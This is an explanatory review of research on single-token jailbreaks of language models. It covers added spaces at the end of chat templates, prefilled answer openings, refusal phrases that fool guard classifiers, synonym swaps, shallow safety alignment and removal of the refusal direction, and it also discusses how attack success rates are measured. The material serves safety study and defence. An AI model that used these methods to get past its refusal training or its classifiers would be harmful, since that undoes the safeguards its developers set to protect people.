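# Single-token jailbreaks of language models and the case for layered defences

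## Tokens, refusals and what counts as a single-token jailbreak

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it reads and writes in units called tokens. Companies and research groups build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are long, with invented scenarios or pages of argument, but researchers have published cases in which adding one token or changing one word turned a refusal into an answer.

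These cases bear on whether a developer can rely on refusal training alone or whether a deployed model needs a layered defence, meaning several safeguards arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail. The evidence is easy to misread because "single-token jailbreak" covers four different changes, which different people can make, and because published success rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

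### How a chat model reads and writes

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Common words usually become one token and rare words several. How the text is split depends on the tokenizer's design. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its newer tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than its earlier one. The same change to a text may therefore be one token for one model and two for another.

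The model writes its answer one token at a time. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

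This procedure is not specific to conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation from a company that distributes many open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's outer safeguards), describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The chat template marks that sequence as a conversation by placing fixed text and role labels around the user's message. A typical template has markers that open and close the user's turn, followed by one that opens the assistant's turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural function and no linguistic content. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

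Developers also train refusal inside this format, so the format can affect safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models trained on another model's outputs with their base models, removing parts of the template step by step. The retrained models were less safe in several conditions. The gap varied with the format, and no single part of the template fully explained it.

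A programmer can sometimes supply the first token or first few tokens of the answer, right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is called prefilling, and it has ordinary uses. In Hugging Face's example, the programmer asks for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and supplies the first characters of a JSON record for the model to complete. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended supplying a single opening brace for the same purpose, because it made the model skip its introductory remarks. Since the model computes each token from everything before it, a supplied opening has the same effect on what follows as one the model wrote.

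### Refusal training, guard classifiers and other safeguards

A model first learns from a vast body of text that includes harmful information. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For refusal, the examples pair harmful requests with replies that decline, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Both steps change how likely the model is to write a given reply, but neither reliably deletes what it learned earlier.

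A model that learns refusal from examples can also learn to refuse because of the wrong feature of a request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this with 256 harmful requests and five alarming words that are common in such data, building one training set for each word. In each set, only the replies to the roughly 51 requests containing that word included an explicit refusal; the other replies gave reasons without one. Each resulting model complied less often with harmless requests containing its word, while its treatment of other requests hardly changed.

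A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and never replies to the user. The instructions reproduced in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) are typical. They list the forbidden categories, include the conversation, and require the classifier to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Developers train guard classifiers on texts already labelled this way. The surrounding software blocks what the classifier marks as unsafe, and an operator can replace the classifier without changing the main model. In *SoK*, a survey of such external checks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the model produces harmful content and the check lets the exchange through.

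*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of attacks and defences, sorts defences by where they act. Fine-tuning acts during training. Before a request reaches the model, a filter can reject it, and an operator can place safety instructions in the template. While the model generates an answer, software can monitor its internal activity or shift token probabilities. Another filter can then block or revise the finished text. The scheme leaves out account-level controls, with which an operator decides who can use the model, as Anthropic did when it made one 2026 model available by invitation only. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately faces only the safeguards built into its parameters.

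### Four changes with one name

Who can make a change matters as much as how well it works, because a weakness that only the person running the model can exploit poses little danger to a hosted chat service.

| Change | Ordinary user of a chat service | Programmer using an interface | Person running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token added at the end of the template | No | No, where the provider applies the template | Yes |
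| Token that opens the answer | Can only ask for it | Yes, where the interface accepts prefilling | Yes |
| Token or phrase that changes a guard classifier's verdict | Directly if the classifier reads requests, indirectly if it reads answers | Same as the ordinary user | Can leave the classifier out |
| Changed word in the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A token at the end of the template comes after the user's message, just before the model starts writing. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that adding one character there can undo refusal in several open-weight models. An ordinary user cannot add text there, because anything typed into a chat window goes in the slot for the user's message, which is earlier in the sequence. An attacker needs control of the template but not access to the model's parameters. Someone who tampered with a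 template in a shared software library would have that control.

A token that opens the answer occupies almost the same position as one at the end of the template, but it counts as the start of the reply rather than part of the frame around the conversation. Access to prefilling has narrowed. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error when a programmer prefills the last assistant turn, though earlier models still accept it. Surveys of jailbreaks may not cover prefilling. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their tests because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

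Adding text to a harmful answer can change a guard classifier's label even if the harmful text stays the same. The best evidence is for short phrases, not single tokens. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train such classifiers, were labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on it could learn to treat refusal language as a sign of harmless content. The researchers then inserted refusal phrases at the start of harmful answers without changing the rest. In the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three phrases changed the label to harmless for 37.72% of the harmful answers; three control sentences did so for 0.71%. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies had rates of about 5%, close to their own control rates. In a real exchange the model writes the answer,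 so a user could get such a phrase into it only through the request.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how changing one word in a request affects refusal in eight open-weight models. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word moved it by at most 2. Adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all eight models had previously answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. Replacing a word with a well-chosen synonym also raised the answer rate on harmful requests, but effective words were hard to choose. The researchers guessed 24 words, from six classes, that might lower refusal when added, and none of the classes did. Any user can change a word, but the researchers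 found the effective ones only by taking measurements inside the models, which users of a hosted service cannot do.

### What a success rate measures

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a model refused, but did not claim that every other answer was harmful. Much of the jailbreak literature is less careful about this distinction. Its standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. This rate means little unless the reader also knows how often the same requests get a harmful answer with no attack.

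Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. When they graded answers for specific and convincing content, one of the models, Vicuna-7B, gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests in their original wording. Appending computer-optimised text raised this to 34%, while translating the requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, lowered it to 6%.

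Models may also answer many unaltered requests because the requests were never very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study. Models in that study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

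The number of tries matters as well. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A fair comparison gives the unaltered request as many tries as the attack, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B each of 50 unaltered requests once, it gave no harmful answers. When they asked each request 100 times in the same words, half of the requests drew at least one answer that the same grader counted as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per unaltered request from the same model at a very high temperature and reached a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, with about as many tries and a somewhat different grader.

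The simplest way to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded is to search the answer for stock phrases of refusal and record a success if there are none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked this method against human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the humans did on average, and it tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. Many answers that contained no refusal were vague, incoherent or beside the point. Their alternative gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is.

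The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) for translation into low-resource languages when they used phrase matching, but only 4 (2.7%) when they used a model that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues. When they read 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 were translations of the request back into English. The lower figure is more believable, but it can't be taken as the true rate because nobody had checked that grader against human judgement.

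Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion when each request gets a single try. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader correctly counts and FPR the share of other answers that it counts by mistake. A grader with an FPR of 10% will report a success rate of about 10% for an attack that never works. Equal accuracy does not make two models comparable: in one of their examples, both models have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

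A safeguard that blocked every request would bring the attack success rate to zero but make the model useless, so researchers also measure false refusal, the refusal or blocking of a harmless request. For a guard classifier, the usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) cites the test question "How can I not bomb the test at school?", in which "bomb" means to fail. The paper's classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless requests in the test. An operator can often reduce successful attacks by accepting more false refusals, or the reverse, so an attack success rate is hard to judge without the false refusal rate.

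## Experiments that add one token

Lin and colleagues discovered the best-documented single-token jailbreak by accident. An error in a separate experiment had added a space to the end of the chat template for Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, which then often answered harmful requests that it normally refused. The four researchers, from the National University of Singapore, posted a preprint covering 11 models in July 2024. The version they published at the AAAI conference in 2025 covers 14 open-weight models and two closed ones, whose parameters are not public. The researchers use the added space to study how models behave and write that they are not proposing a practical attack.

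### What one space changed

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that includes requests for misinformation, pornography and help with crimes. They put each request into each model's default template, once unchanged and once with a single space added after the text that opens the assistant's turn. They graded the answers by phrase matching, counting any answer without a stock refusal as harmful.

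| Model | Success rate, unchanged template | Success rate, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 14 models the rate rose by at least 37 percentage points. Larger models were not clearly better protected, as Mixtral-8x7B, one of the two largest, went from 22% to 79%. Falcon-7B already answered most of the requests without the added space, so there were few refusals left to remove. Only Llama-3-8B and the two sizes of Llama-2 still refused nearly every request. Small differences in these figures mean little, since each is based on 100 requests and the preprint gives both 84% and 87% for Falcon-7B with the same added space.

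The effect depended heavily on where the space was placed. In the preprint, Lin and colleagues also put it at the start of Vicuna-7B's template, just before the user's message and just after it. In all three places the rate was 3%, the same as with no added space. Doubling the spaces between the parts of the template had no effect either, and replacing them with line breaks lowered the rate to 1%. Of these positions, an ordinary user can add a space only inside or beside the message, where it did not change the rate.

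A larger change to the template could also weaken refusal. When the researchers gave models a template designed for a different model, as an engineer might do by mistake when switching models, most models produced more harmful answers even without an added space. Mistral-7B was the exception. But the added space had its greatest effect in each model's own template, so using the correct template did not protect a model from it.

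Other single characters at the end of the template also raised the rate, by amounts that varied widely between models. A randomly chosen punctuation mark raised Vicuna-7B's rate to 53%. The researchers read the answers and found that these other characters were more likely than the space to produce gibberish, so the space gives the clearest evidence. Llama-2-7B resisted only certain tokens, since the space had no effect on it but one of the other characters raised its rate to 37%.

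### The two closed models

The researchers could not edit the templates of closed models, so they added the token by prefilling instead. They tried a dozen tokens on each model. The highest rate was 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up from a base rate of 0%, and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, up from 19%. Adding only a space did not raise the rate for either model.

The highest of twelve results is weak evidence of what a typical token does. The token with the highest rate on Claude was a whole word that earlier researchers had used for this purpose, and it did not raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues write that both models "demonstrate the same behavior" as the open ones. Their data support the narrower claim that adding one token could undo many refusals in each closed model, but adding a lone space, the token their explanation concerns, could not.

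### From a lone space to a numbered list

The researchers attribute the space's effect to how tokenizers treat spaces and to what usually follows a lone space in training text.

In written English a space comes before almost every word, and tokenizers usually store the space and the word after it as one token. A token for a space by itself exists, but it is rare in tokenized text. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause. Before a tokenizer learns its vocabulary, software splits the training text just before each space, so the learned tokens can begin with a space but cannot end with one. This is why programmers are commonly advised not to end a prompt with a space, which gives the model the first piece of a token that it would normally receive whole.

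In an example from the same paper, Xu and colleagues gave a small Llama model the phrase "natural language processing" without its final letter. The model assigned the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002, although no other continuation makes nearly as much sense. In its training text, "processing" had always been a single token, so separate fragments were evidence that a different word was coming. The whole phrase was about 30 million times less probable with the forced break than with the normal division into tokens.

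A lone space followed by an ordinary word is also an unusual sequence. If a model normally opens a refusal with a token that joins a space to "I", that token no longer fits well once the template has supplied the space. Xu and colleagues did not study refusal, so applying their result here is an inference, but it agrees with what Lin and colleagues propose.

Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, through six tokenizers that the models use and recorded which token followed each lone space. For five of the tokenizers, the next token was a number in 96% to 100% of cases. For Falcon's, it was a number in 53% of cases and punctuation in 34%. A model that has learned this pattern should be more likely to begin its response with a number when its template ends in a lone space.

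A number at the start of an answer suggests a numbered list, a common format for helpful answers. A model that has written "1." is likely to continue with the first item rather than an apology. The researchers searched a version of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, from which refusals had been removed. About 27% of its 365,184 answers contained a numbered list. This figure supports the claim that lists are common, but it cannot show how much rarer they are in refusals, because the data contained none.

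To check the account against the models themselves, the researchers compared the 5, 10, 30 and 100 most probable next tokens with and without the added space in the nine smaller models. In the affected models the two sets overlapped very little, so the space had changed a large part of the prediction beyond the single most likely token. In Llama-2 and Llama-3 the sets of 100 tokens were almost identical.

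None of the nine models ever produced a number as the first token of an answer without the space, but with it Guanaco-7B did so for 98% of the requests, Mistral-7B for 97% and Vicuna-7B for 82%. Attack success rates on these three models rose by between 37 and 97 percentage points, as expected from the explanation.

### Where the explanation fits less well

The other six models never began their answers with a number, yet two of them still lost most of their refusals. Llama-7B, the oldest Llama model in the study, went from 1% to 92%, although its first token was a space whether or not the researchers had added one. ChatGLM-6B went from 8% to 62%, and its answers began mostly with letters. Llama-7B's second token could have been a number, which a test of first tokens would miss, but ChatGLM-6B seems to need a different explanation. The researchers wrote in the preprint that all the models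 except Llama-2 and Llama-3 tended to produce numbers after the space, but in the published version they say only that several did.

MPT-7B's most probable next tokens changed about as much as Vicuna-7B's, but its jailbreak success rate rose only from 15% to 21%. A large change in the predicted opening of a response is evidently not enough to stop a model from refusing. The researchers describe MPT-7B as one of the models with the highest success rates, but their own results contradict this.

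The pattern in the C4 samples also does not explain why the space affected some models and not others. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B use the same tokenizer, so the C4 test gives the same result for both, but one went to 100% and the other stayed at 0%. Lone spaces in the training text can at most give a model a tendency. Something else must determine whether that tendency overrides refusal, and the researchers looked for it in fine-tuning.

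The researchers noticed that Llama-2 always begins its answers with a space. An added space therefore puts the model where it would have been after generating its first token, and it continues with a word. Llama-7B also begins with a space but was highly vulnerable, so beginning with a space is not enough to protect a model. The researchers inferred that Llama-2 had learned during fine-tuning how to continue safely after a space.

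They tested this idea by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples of instructions and answers, with a space token in front of each example for one copy. When a space was added to the end of the template, attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary copy and 23% on the other. Since the two copies differed only in the added spaces, this is the strongest causal evidence in the study. It supports the claim that a model copes better with a token in a given position if fine-tuning has put that token there, which is more modest than the claim about numbered lists. The protection was also narrow, because other punctuation marks still worked on the copy trained with spaces.

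### Why the last position has special influence

The preprint adds a mathematical argument for why a token at the end can do more than one placed earlier. It concerns attention, the operation by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. In a simplified version with one attention operation, let x be the vector that represents the last token, x_j the vector for the token at position j, and H a matrix of learned parameters. The last position gives position j the weight

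A_j = exp(xᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(xᵀHx_r)

where the sum runs over all positions. A token inserted earlier adds a term to the denominator. This reduces all the existing weights by the same factor and leaves their proportions as they were. A token added at the end replaces x with a new vector s, which can change the proportions completely.

Lin and colleagues then consider a set of tokens that the model must attend to in order to recognise a request as harmful. They prove that some s makes the weight on every token in the set arbitrarily small, provided that the set has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions and that H is positive definite (vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero vector v). They choose s so that sᵀHq = 0 for each token q in the set, which fixes the numerator of its weight at exp(0) = 1. The denominator contains exp(sᵀHs), which grows without limit as s gets longer, so the weight shrinks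 towards zero.

The theorem shows that one final vector could in principle hide the harmful part of a request from this operation, but not that the space is such a vector. The proof allows s to be any vector, whereas a vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, and the learned matrices of a real model need not be positive definite. Real models also have many attention operations in many layers. The direct evidence that the last position matters is still the test in which the researchers moved the space around Vicuna-7B's template.

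### How far the results can be trusted

The danger is limited because an attacker needs access to the template, and anyone with that access to an open-weight model usually has other ways to weaken refusal. Harm is more likely to come from a mistake. The researchers point out that an engineer can easily leave an extra space at the end of a long template and will have trouble noticing it. Poor documentation makes such mistakes more likely, and the researchers found descriptions of the fine-tuning template in the papers for only four of the model families they studied. For a company that runs an open-weight model in its own product, the study is mainly a reason to check the exact text sent to the model and to test refusal in that format.

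The grading is weaker, because phrase matching greatly overstated success in tests by Souly and colleagues. The two lead authors checked 80 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic grade for 74 of them (92.5%). The six errors included harmless answers, refusals in other languages, and gibberish or computer code. The researchers argue in the preprint that gibberish is still a failure, because the model should have refused. That is reasonable for measuring refusal, but gibberish gives nobody dangerous help.

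The hand check may also overstate the accuracy of the grading. The sample contained ten answers from each of eight models, and two of the models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, almost always refused. A plain refusal is easy to grade, so the error rate among answers counted as harmful could be higher than 7.5%. Some answers that passed the check were only technically harmful. One, which the researchers present as a success, is a spoof news report about the moon landing on the White House, written in response to a request for fake news.

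Later work gives further reason to read the percentages as measures of how often models stopped refusing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that phrase matching can detect refusal to some extent but is largely ineffective at determining whether a model did what the user asked. Using a language model as the grader does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a yes-or-no jailbreak grader recorded successful jailbreaks on 61% to 70% of harmless requests, even though these involved no attack. On harmful requests, the success rate it recorded was within one percentage point of the share of answers without a refusal.

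These grading problems don't change the main finding. The same grader scored both columns of the table, and even an error rate several times higher than 7.5% could not explain most of Vicuna-7B's rise from 3% to 100%. They matter more for smaller changes, such as MPT-7B's six points, and for characters that often produced gibberish.

The models still worked with the space added. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict marking and from 42.2% to 40.9% under more flexible marking, while the success rate of harmful requests rose by 37 points. A single character elsewhere in the prompt can do more damage to ordinary tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the character that separates worked examples altered benchmark scores so much that the choice could put any of the tested models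 in first place. Language models are thus sensitive to formatting in general, and this sensitivity also affects refusal.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Several newer studies have tested related changes, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the lone-space test on models from 2025 or 2026, so its success rates should not be applied to current models.

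Some studies have made small changes to the request instead of the template. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that random edits to requests can get past refusal training with little effort, but left open why single characters have this effect. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that slight changes to prompts produced statistically significant changes in attack success. In some configurations, more than 60% of cases went from safe to unsafe. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback changed less. That study again used models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, so it extends the earlier findings, but not to newer models.

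In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used prefilling to get harmful answers from all the recent open-weight models they tested, but with longer openings written for each request.

The closest recent counterpart is *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, the model before developers fine-tune it as an assistant. Such a model refuses some requests because its training text contains refusals. When the researchers did not supply an opening for its response, the model gave harmful answers in 27.3% of tries on 200 unsafe requests. When they supplied a short word as the opening, the rate rose to 42.4% with one form of the word and fell to 0.2% with another, although the two forms differed only in whitespace and punctuation.

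This result supports the general idea that characters with almost no meaning can decide whether a model refuses, and it shows that changing them can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. With the safer form, the model usually began by reasoning about the request and then identified it as harmful. Wang and colleagues link the effects of openings to training data through separate retraining experiments. However, this test differs considerably from the lone-space test because the opening contained a word and the model had received no assistant training. The benefit also did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models, which refused less often with the form that made Olmo safer.

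## Why the first tokens of an answer matter so much

An added space at the end of the template or a supplied opening word changes only the start of an answer, yet the rest can change with it. The token-by-token product for the probability of an answer explains how. Its factors fall into two groups, those for the opening and those for everything after it:

p(opening, rest | request) = p(opening | request) × p(rest | request, opening)

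Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with a compliant opening 2% of the time. It never gives a harmful answer after the refusal, but it does so 90% of the time after the compliant opening. The model then gives a harmful answer in 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of tries and looks fairly safe in an ordinary test. If someone supplies the compliant opening, the rate rises to 90%.

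An attacker can also exploit the same gap by trying repeatedly. At 1.8% per try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent tries is about 84%. More training of the same kind may not close the gap. If it cuts the probability of the compliant opening from 2% to 0.2%, the ordinary rate falls to 0.18%, but the rate with the opening supplied is still 90%. A different model might produce the opening 2% of the time but continue harmfully from it only 5% of the time. Its ordinary rate would be 0.1%, so the two models would look about equally safe until someone supplied the opening.

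### What refusal training changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. They call this "shallow safety alignment". To test it, they compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had not yet learned to refuse. They took harmful answers to 330 requests, fed them to both versions, and compared the predictions for the next token at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

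D(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the chat and base versions give to token v. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model.

The researchers also tried the reverse, starting base models' answers with a short refusal. This cut the share of requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the base version of Llama-2-7B, depending on the refusal's wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that a text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training can therefore appear to succeed by making a refusing opening likely and changing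 little else.

Qi and colleagues explain why safety training tends to affect only the first few tokens of an answer. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces, and once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests begin with a refusal, there are few harmful openings left to penalise.

The resulting refusals are very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with one of two phrases. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that every refusal they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". This suggests that newer models also begin their refusals in a uniform way, but it does not show how they would continue after a different opening.

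Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often it continued harmfully. Supplying five tokens produced harmful continuations 42.1% of the time, and supplying 40 raised this only to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first few tokens. The opening did not fully determine the rest of the answer, however, since more than two-fifths of the continuations were harmless even after 40 harmful tokens.

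Shallow safety training also helps to explain attacks that don't supply the start of the answer. Many computer-generated additions to a request are optimised only to make a compliant opening more likely. Fine-tuning can remove refusal quickly for a similar reason. In one experiment, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the predictions for the first tokens changed most.

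This concentration at the start also occurs outside safety. Wang and colleagues compared the base models Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found that the predictions differed most at the first two tokens and little afterwards. When the base version of Olmo continued openings written by the trained version, it solved about as many problems as the trained version. Shallow refusal may be one case of a general tendency for training to make existing behaviour more likely by changing how answers begin.

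Most language models write from left to right, so the first tokens in an answer are also the first that the model chooses. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many rounds, not necessarily in reading order. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed a compliant phrase at different places in the blank answer before generation began. LLaDA-8B-Instruct normally gave harmful answers to 1.29% of the requests. The rate rose to 93.93% with the phrase at the start and to 29.71% with it three-quarters of the way through. The corresponding rates for Dream-v0-Instruct-7B were 1.92%, 74.12% and 5.11%.

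A phrase chosen early in generation can therefore affect safety even when it appears late in the text, although the effect is larger at the start. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because a phrase fixed in advance is also visible to the model in every later round. Signs of refusal appeared during the generation of 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model settled on refusal words in only 4.1% of cases.

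### One word with two effects

The clearest example of what an opening can do is still the test in which Wang and colleagues gave the base version of Olmo-3-7B the same short word in two forms that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Their requests came from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, included to measure false refusal. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it asks how to stop a computer program.

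The researchers collected eight answers to each request at a temperature of 0.6. WildGuard, a guard classifier, then labelled each answer for refusal and for harm.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
| Short word, less safe form | 38.3% | 42.4% | 9.2% |
| Same word, safer form | 81.9% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

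The researchers got the same rates of harm when they kept the comma after the word and changed only what came before it, so the comma was not the cause.

The safer form raised the refusal rate and also made the remaining answers less harmful. Olmo still answered about 18% of the unsafe requests without refusing, but only about 1% of those answers were harmful, compared with 69% of the answers without a refusal under the less safe form. The answers averaged about 600 tokens with the safer form and 140 with the other. In the published answers to one unsafe request, the model identified the request as illegal with the safer form but went straight into instructions with the other.

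When the answer opened with an apology, the model refused about 99% of the unsafe requests but also about 89% of the safe ones. The safer form of the short word instead slightly reduced false refusals. An opening can therefore make a model more selective about which requests it refuses, as well as more or less willing to answer overall.

WildGuard's harmful label also covered answers that only began to comply or repeated the request, so the 42.4% is not the rate at which the model gave usable instructions. The same classifier labelled both sets of answers, and the difference between 42.4% and 0.2% is too large for the broad label to explain. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for a deployed assistant, because companies do not normally offer a base model as an assistant and the test used plain speaker labels instead of a chat template.

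### How a word acquires its effect

Starting Olmo's answers to mathematics problems with the nearly meaningless word "okay" made the model reason at length and improved its accuracy. The later part of its training data contained many worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of these began with "okay". Wang and colleagues changed the training data to find out whether this association had caused the effect.

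The researchers trained three copies of the model from the same intermediate version, each on about 10 billion tokens, with the same data order and random seed. The first copy received the original data. In the second copy's data, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third copy's data, they made the same replacement and also put "okay" in place of the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer texts. They then used each word to open answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

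| Opening word | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also attached to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | 31.9% correct | 38.3% correct | 0.2% correct |
| Chicken | 2.4% correct | 37.2% correct | 40.1% correct |

With the original training data, "chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, "chicken" led to reasoning, and accuracy with the word on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.2% to 60.6%. The model still described a chicken as a bird in other contexts. Because the runs differed only in the edited words, the change is strong evidence that associations in the training data can give an arbitrary word its effect.

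The word "okay" kept its effect after the researchers removed it from this stage of training, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. The removal did make the model almost stop choosing the word, whose probability in the usual position fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. In the factorisation, p(opening | request) collapsed while the continuation after that opening hardly changed. Shallow refusal training similarly leaves compliant openings rarely chosen but still effective when someone supplies them. The effect of "okay" disappeared only when new data paired the word with something else.

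This retraining tested reasoning, not refusal. The researchers did not edit the refusals in the training data and then measure how the model responded to harmful requests, so their evidence linking training data to refusal is less direct. It comes from comparing the model's internal activations during its answers with its activations on training documents. An apologetic opening moved the answer activations closer to those on documents containing refusals. Both forms of the short word moved them closer to those on worked reasoning, even though the two forms had very different rates of harm.

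The two forms differed in strength. Right after the safer form, all of the most similar training examples came from worked reasoning, compared with a quarter after the other form. This fits the idea that the safer form leads the model to reason through the request first. But this is a correlation, and the effect of openings varies between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no opening that improved its reasoning.

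### The refusal direction

Activations also allow a more direct test of how a model decides to refuse. At each token and in each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other:

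r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They took these activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the answer, which is also where the lone space had its effect. From the candidate directions at different layers and positions, they chose the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

If r̂ is this direction scaled to length one and x is an activation, then removing the direction gives

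x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

and adding it gives x′ = x + r. The researchers tested both changes on 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests and led to unsafe answers. Adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

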